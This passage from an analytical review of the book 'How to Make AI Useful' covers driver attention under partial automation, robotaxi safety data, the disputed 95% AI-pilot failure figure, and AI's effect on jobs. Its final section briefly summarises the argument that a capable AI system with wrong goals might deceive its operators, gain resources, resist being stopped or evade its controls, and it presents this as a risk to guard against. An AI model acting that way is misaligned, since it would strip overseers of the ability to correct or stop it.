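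Two years later, Morando, Gershon and colleagues, including Reimer, published *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), a study of where drivers looked. They compared drivers' glances before and after 290 non-emergency occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off on the highway. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer. Their most frequent off-road glances were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 63 metres in two seconds. Drivers did not make up for the longer glances away with longer looks at the road.

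CleanTechnica (2021) objected to some headlines that treated this as proof that every Tesla driver becomes inattentive, because glance patterns cannot show that. A driver may look at a screen because the road ahead is empty, then look up as traffic thickens. Both studies' findings would be explained if drivers relax when the road seems easy and take over when they see trouble coming. This strategy works for a merging lorry or a junction ahead but fails when a hazard appears without warning, which neither study tested.

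A second 2021 paper from the group, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, complicates the view that drivers stop paying attention because they get bored. Among 16 Tesla owners, glances down or at the centre console rose above 18% immediately after Autopilot came on, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. These changes happened too fast to be the result of drifting attention. The drivers seem to have treated switching on the system as permission to do something else, so reminders that appear only after a long drive would come too late.

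More recent work suggests that how a system responds to the driver's steering matters as well. Super Cruise and both Tesla systems stop centring the car in its lane when the driver steers, while Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of all four makes. Those whose cars allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, thinks drivers may hesitate to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system every time. The survey measured what people say they would do, and different makes may attract different drivers. Still, any such problem would affect Super Cruise, which Reimer prefers, as well as the Tesla system he criticises.

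### Driverless cars and public trust

Reimer expects automation to succeed eventually, though he has said it could take a century or more. He has much less confidence in the companies now building driverless cars. In March 2026 he saw at least a double-digit chance that their efforts would collapse and the industry would have to start again 20 or 30 years later.

One of his reasons is cost. "Driverless is not human less," he said on the Automotive Leaders Podcast, and he suspects that maintaining these systems will cost more than building them. Robotaxis also need remote help. When the software in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cannot determine whether the car may drive round an obstacle, the car sends a question to a member of staff. As Reimer understands it, that person advises the car but does not steer it. He calls the amount of human support "enormous" but doesn't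 say how often cars request help or how many cars one person can support, which would determine how much labour the system saves. The arrangement avoids part of Bainbridge's problem because staff can answer questions without monitoring a car through long periods when nothing happens, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

His other reason is that he thinks some companies are deploying cars quickly to shape policy before governments have made up their minds. He wants society, not the companies, to decide how safe is safe enough. He would also ask whether poorer districts will get the service, and who will carry passengers after an earthquake in San Francisco if half the taxis are driverless and their operator judges the roads too dangerous. These are good questions for a city to ask before human drivers leave the business. He does not say how the public should set the safety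 standard, or whether to compare a robotaxi with the average driver or with a sober, careful one.

Reimer favours a moderate amount of regulation. He says airlines had a poor safety record until regulators stepped in, though he thinks later deregulation also helped the industry. He wants companies to report data, and he wants a protected market for those that invest responsibly. He also admires the regulation of medicines, in which a company shows that its product works on the evidence available, then corrects it as more is learned. He thinks China now leads in regulating both driver assistance and more automated cars. He doesn't consider its rules perfect, but he says China is putting sensible solutions in place while Western countries are still debating them. He names no particular rule, so it is hard to judge whether China's rules are better or just came sooner.

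Reimer fears that without such rules there will be another "sentinel event", a grave incident that turns the public against the technology. He thinks it is only a matter of time, and says people have forgotten Uber and Cruise. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee meant to be supervising it looked at a phone. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise did not give regulators a full account and lost its permits in California, and GM later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

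Both companies left the business, but Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's collapse. Its own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Independent researchers have found similar results. Driverless companies must report minor bumps that most people would never mention to the police, so in *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, a smaller reduction that makes sense because Waymo does not control the car behind.

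The evidence covers only the places where Waymo operates. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that insurers still want claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes. There is also little evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a driverless fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare death rates with confidence.

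Waymo's cars also make mistakes that few human drivers would. In December 2023, two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix minutes apart because their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. The recall is closer to the approach Reimer admires in medicine, where companies correct a product as they learn more, than to the collapse he fears. A death might well provoke a harsher response.

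Waymo's record counts against "copilot, not autopilot". On present evidence, driverless cars crash less than human drivers do, and systems that need a driver to supervise them have no proven safety benefit. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Waymo runs a managed fleet in chosen areas with staff on call, whereas a private car has to work for any owner. Reimer may also be right that the business will never be profitable. But driving is no longer a simple example of a task where the human has to stay in charge.

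### From the road to the office

On the Automotive Leaders Podcast, Reimer argued that automation had not solved self-driving and would not solve call centres or other such work. Even if he were right about cars, the second claim would not follow. A driver may have one second to correct a mistake, but someone editing a report can read it again the next morning, and a customer who gets a wrong answer can often ring back. Many office tasks therefore allow supervision that would be too slow on a highway.

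The attention problem does carry over. A clerk who approves invoices that AI has checked may see 500 correct ones in a row and stop reading them properly. A mistake may then be harder to discover than a crash, because nothing visible happens when a firm pays the wrong supplier. Faulty software may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of invoices before anyone notices. When an action is hard to reverse, such as sending confidential files to a stranger, a company should treat the person approving it more like a driver and give them time and a reason to check it.

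Offices could adapt driver monitoring without pointing cameras at their staff. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A company could plant a few known errors in the invoices its clerks check and count how many they catch, provided it removed any they missed before paying.

It could also change whether the person or the machine does the monitoring. IIHS counts automatic emergency braking among its proven safety features, and with it the person drives while the machine watches for danger, which it can do without getting bored. Reimer's use of a chatbot as an editor follows the same pattern. He would like cars to do more of this, for instance by briefly holding a call from his children while he leaves a busy highway. The word "copilot" can describe this arrangement, but it applies equally well to Autopilot, in which the machine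 drives and the person monitors it.

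## How was the book received, and how have its claims held up?

*How to Make AI Useful* has been warmly received, but mostly by endorsers, podcast hosts and event organisers, who had little reason to look for faults. No newspaper, magazine or scholarly journal seems to have reviewed it as of December 2026. Similar books do get reviewed; Kirkus Reviews, for example, covered a January 2026 book by Christopher Mims, who also concludes that AI is a tool and an assistant.

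### Endorsements and publicity

The US distributor's page for How to Make AI Useful carries seven endorsements. Several endorsers praise Reimer and Lindkvist for avoiding both enthusiasm and alarm. Junko Yoshida, a technology journalist and former global editor-in-chief of EE Times, writes that the book's main purpose is neither "selling" nor "denouncing" AI. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, likes its attention to institutions and human factors, which he thinks people overlook when they pursue better model performance.

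Will Knight, a senior writer at WIRED, singles out Reimer's work on self-driving cars. Rana el Kaliouby, co-founder of Affectiva, highlights the question of whether people will let AI change them. Joseph Coughlin, founder and director of the MIT AgeLab, and Kevin Clark, who runs the car-parts supplier Aptiv, stress how people apply AI.

Endorsements like these are weak evidence of quality because publishers print only the favourable ones. Some of the endorsers also have ties to the authors. Reimer works in Coughlin's lab, Muñoz works for the organisation whose invitation led to the book, and the seventh endorser, Martijn Lofvers, is connected with Supply Chain Media, which later hosted a webinar with Lindkvist. Their praise may be sincere, but the endorsements from Knight and Yoshida, who have no such obvious tie, are more informative. Knight, however, writes only that Reimer's work "seems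 to offer" profound lessons.

Podcast hosts were friendly too. The hosts of Building AI Boston introduced themselves as huge fans of the book, and Griffiths highly recommended it on the Automotive Leaders Podcast, though she did not ask Reimer about the 95% failure rate he cited. Reimer also appeared on UX Soup's *How to Make AI Useful with MIT's Bryan Reimer* (2026), and both authors were guests on their publisher's podcast, in LID Radio Podcast's *How to Make AI Useful with Bryan Reimer & Magnus Lindkvist*. Lindkvist turned Wow, Whoa and Grow into a conference keynote for Gartner, the firm whose Hype Cycle had influenced the book.

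Ordinary readers have left a few short reviews. One listener, who works at Amazon, concluded from the audiobook that a system fails if it adds mental burden. That rule is too simple, because checking an AI's work adds mental burden but is often worthwhile.

Lofvers writes that Reimer and Lindkvist keep the book from becoming outdated quickly by comparing AI with electricity. The comparison may last, but some of what Reimer has said in interviews about AI's abilities is already out of date.

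### Does AI automate only the basics?

Reimer said in November 2025 that AI "really only automates the basics right now", meaning tasks with black-and-white answers. He expected it to improve, but in March 2026 he still thought that automation usually worked in well-defined, almost simplistic processes, and that people could reason in ways algorithms could not.

He underestimated AI even in 2025. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By late 2026 his claim was plainly wrong. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

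In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

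Reimer's description combines how hard a task is with how easy its result is to check. A Lean proof is easy to check because the computer either accepts or rejects each step, yet nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years. Software is also fairly easy to check, since developers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Before handing a task to AI, a manager should therefore ask how anyone would know if the result was wrong. Settling a dispute between two employees takes less mathematical skill than proving a theorem, but no program can check whether the manager settled it fairly.

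The proof also complicates "copilot, not autopilot". The work began as the kind of collaboration Reimer recommends. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A company that divides the work between people and AI at the start of a project may find that the division no longer makes sense halfway through.

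Lindkvist's claims are easier to defend than Reimer's because they concern what companies have managed to do with AI. In an August 2026 account of one of his talks, Celebrity Speakers Ltd describes AI in supply chains as a helpful individual assistant and not yet "an autonomous corporate brain". It also mentions financial technology firms that tried to replace their entire customer service departments, then quickly reversed course. AI can be capable of difficult work while most firms still use it for simple work, as the book's argument about slow institutions would predict. This doesn't establish that firms get so little from AI, and Reimer's best-known figure on that point is unreliable.

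### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The figure Reimer cites comes from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They belong to NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops ways for AI agents to work together across the internet. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune's early coverage (2025) instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

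The researchers distinguished general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools built for a particular task. They counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The shares of organisations that reached each stage were:

| Kind of AI | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
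| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row, including the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. On these numbers, the failure rate is 75% for pilots of task-specific tools and about 20% for chatbots, both below the 95% claimed for AI pilots.

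Challapally and colleagues also describe the result in incompatible ways. In their summary, 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", but they also write that 5% of pilots are extracting millions in value. A pilot that saved a company $50,000 would fit neither description. BigDATAwire objects that the researchers counted pilots as failures even if they brought some benefit, and that they barely explained how they calculated the 95%. Challapally and colleagues concede that their figures are only "directionally accurate" and come from individual interviews instead of company accounts, and that organisations may define success differently.

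Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School does not think that concession is enough. In Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), he calls on the project to release its full data or retract the report. Neon Vagabond's *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* gives a longer version of the critique, pointing out that the researchers list an interview question about return on investment but give no information about the answers. If 95% of the people they asked had reported no return, one would expect the researchers to publish that.

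The project may also have had an interest in the result. Kahn (2025) notes in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that NANDA might benefit if companies concluded that current AI was failing and that they needed networks of agents instead, though he sees no sign that this skewed the findings. He also mentions other surveys that found high failure rates. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. These figures differ so much because the surveys counted different things.

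Reimer stated the figure more cautiously than the headlines did, saying that some MIT research "has suggested up to 95%". His advice to start with small trials doesn't depend on the figure, because a company would still have good reason to keep pilots cheap if three in four failed.

The interviews in the NANDA report support Reimer's argument better than its headline does. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. A corporate lawyer told the researchers that her firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, yet she kept returning to ChatGPT for drafts because she could guide it until she got what she needed. For high-stakes work, she wanted a system that remembered her clients' preferences. The story fits Reimer's definition of usefulness well, because the firm paid for a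 capability that the lawyer found less useful than ChatGPT for drafting.

But the report and its press coverage differ on why pilots fail. Kahn says the main problem is that people and organisations don't know how to use AI, which would support Reimer's emphasis on human behaviour. Challapally and colleagues put more blame on tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to the business. If they are right, better technology would solve much of the problem, and companies would need less of the cultural change that Reimer recommends.

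### Does AI change jobs more than it removes them?

When MIT CTL announced the book in October 2025, Reimer said that "AI's story isn't about replacing us". A month later he said that automation "doesn't replace work, it changes the nature of it". He also suspected that companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs they would have made anyway, and gave Amazon's announcement of 30,000 job cuts as an example. In March 2026 he said that some firms were cutting staff to pay for data centres, and welcomed IBM's renewed commitment to hiring younger skilled workers.

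The NANDA researchers found some support for him in 2025. Most of the AI projects they studied had not reduced staff, and executives disagreed about what would happen to hiring over the next three to five years. However, the most successful companies were saving money on outsourcing and outside agencies. A firm can truthfully report that none of its employees lost their jobs to AI even if people at its contractors did.

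A newer report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, suggests that jobs can also disappear when employers don't hire. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring and mention AI only as a possible cause.

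Their caution is sensible. In April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only about five months, and few employers could have replaced office staff with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and some technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A pre-pandemic trend is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar occupations or employers that differed in their exposure to it.

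Reimer's doubts about layoffs are compatible with these findings, but they offer little comfort to a graduate looking for a first job, because employers can shrink a profession without dismissing anyone if they stop replacing the people who leave. Reimer talks mostly about people who already have jobs and must adapt to AI, and he pays too little attention to those who never get hired.

Taken literally, the claim that AI changes more jobs than it removes would probably hold even if AI had caused the whole gap, because AI has almost certainly changed the work of far more than 1.5 million people. The stronger claim that automation doesn't replace work would not hold in that case, and it is doubtful anyway, because a driverless taxi removes a driver's job even if it creates another for someone who responds to the car's requests for guidance.

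### Should leaders ignore "doom-mongering"?

*How to Make AI Useful* says little about the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Lindkvist objects to "doom-mongering" on the grounds that it doesn't help leaders, not that the warnings are false. An early blurb for the book likewise promised readers better questions than those of the "AI extremists".

Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, think leaders should attend to severe risks now. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that companies are racing to build systems that can plan and pursue goals on their own, though nobody knows how to ensure that those goals are the ones people intend. A capable system with the wrong goals might deceive its operators, gain resources and resist being stopped. People might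 then permanently lose control of it, and in the worst case humanity could die out.

Nobody can say with confidence how likely this is. But the argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough to justify precautions against an irreversible loss.

It also leads to practical advice. Bengio and colleagues want AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and governments to prepare rules that tighten automatically if AI becomes more capable. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced systems. People may disagree with these proposals, but they are not just philosophy, and the policymakers among the book's intended readers could act on some of them.

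Lindkvist's remark is more reasonable if he has an ordinary manager in mind. The head of a furniture company can do almost nothing about runaway AI, but she can stop her staff from sending confidential files to a chatbot. Thinking about distant scenarios may distract her from harms she could prevent. This is the best reply Reimer and Lindkvist have, and Reimer's support for guardrails and regulation strengthens it.

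He also promotes AI 2030, an international effort to encourage responsible AI, and in March 2026 he was helping to publicise its Boston chapter's first event. He told Building AI Boston that the group accepts the case for profit and growth but wants companies to pursue them responsibly. He thinks this includes being open about what a system is for, how it will work and whether it keeps meeting society's needs.

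These measures would help with some severe risks. A company that reports failures honestly is more likely to notice that an AI agent has evaded its controls. But Reimer and Lindkvist's general approach is to experiment, let people object and repair what goes wrong, which works only if repair is still possible. People can fix a bad meeting summary or a faulty invoice system. Bengio is concerned about systems whose failures people may not be able to repair, so leaders who build or regulate the most powerful AI need to decide in advance which experiments they will not run.
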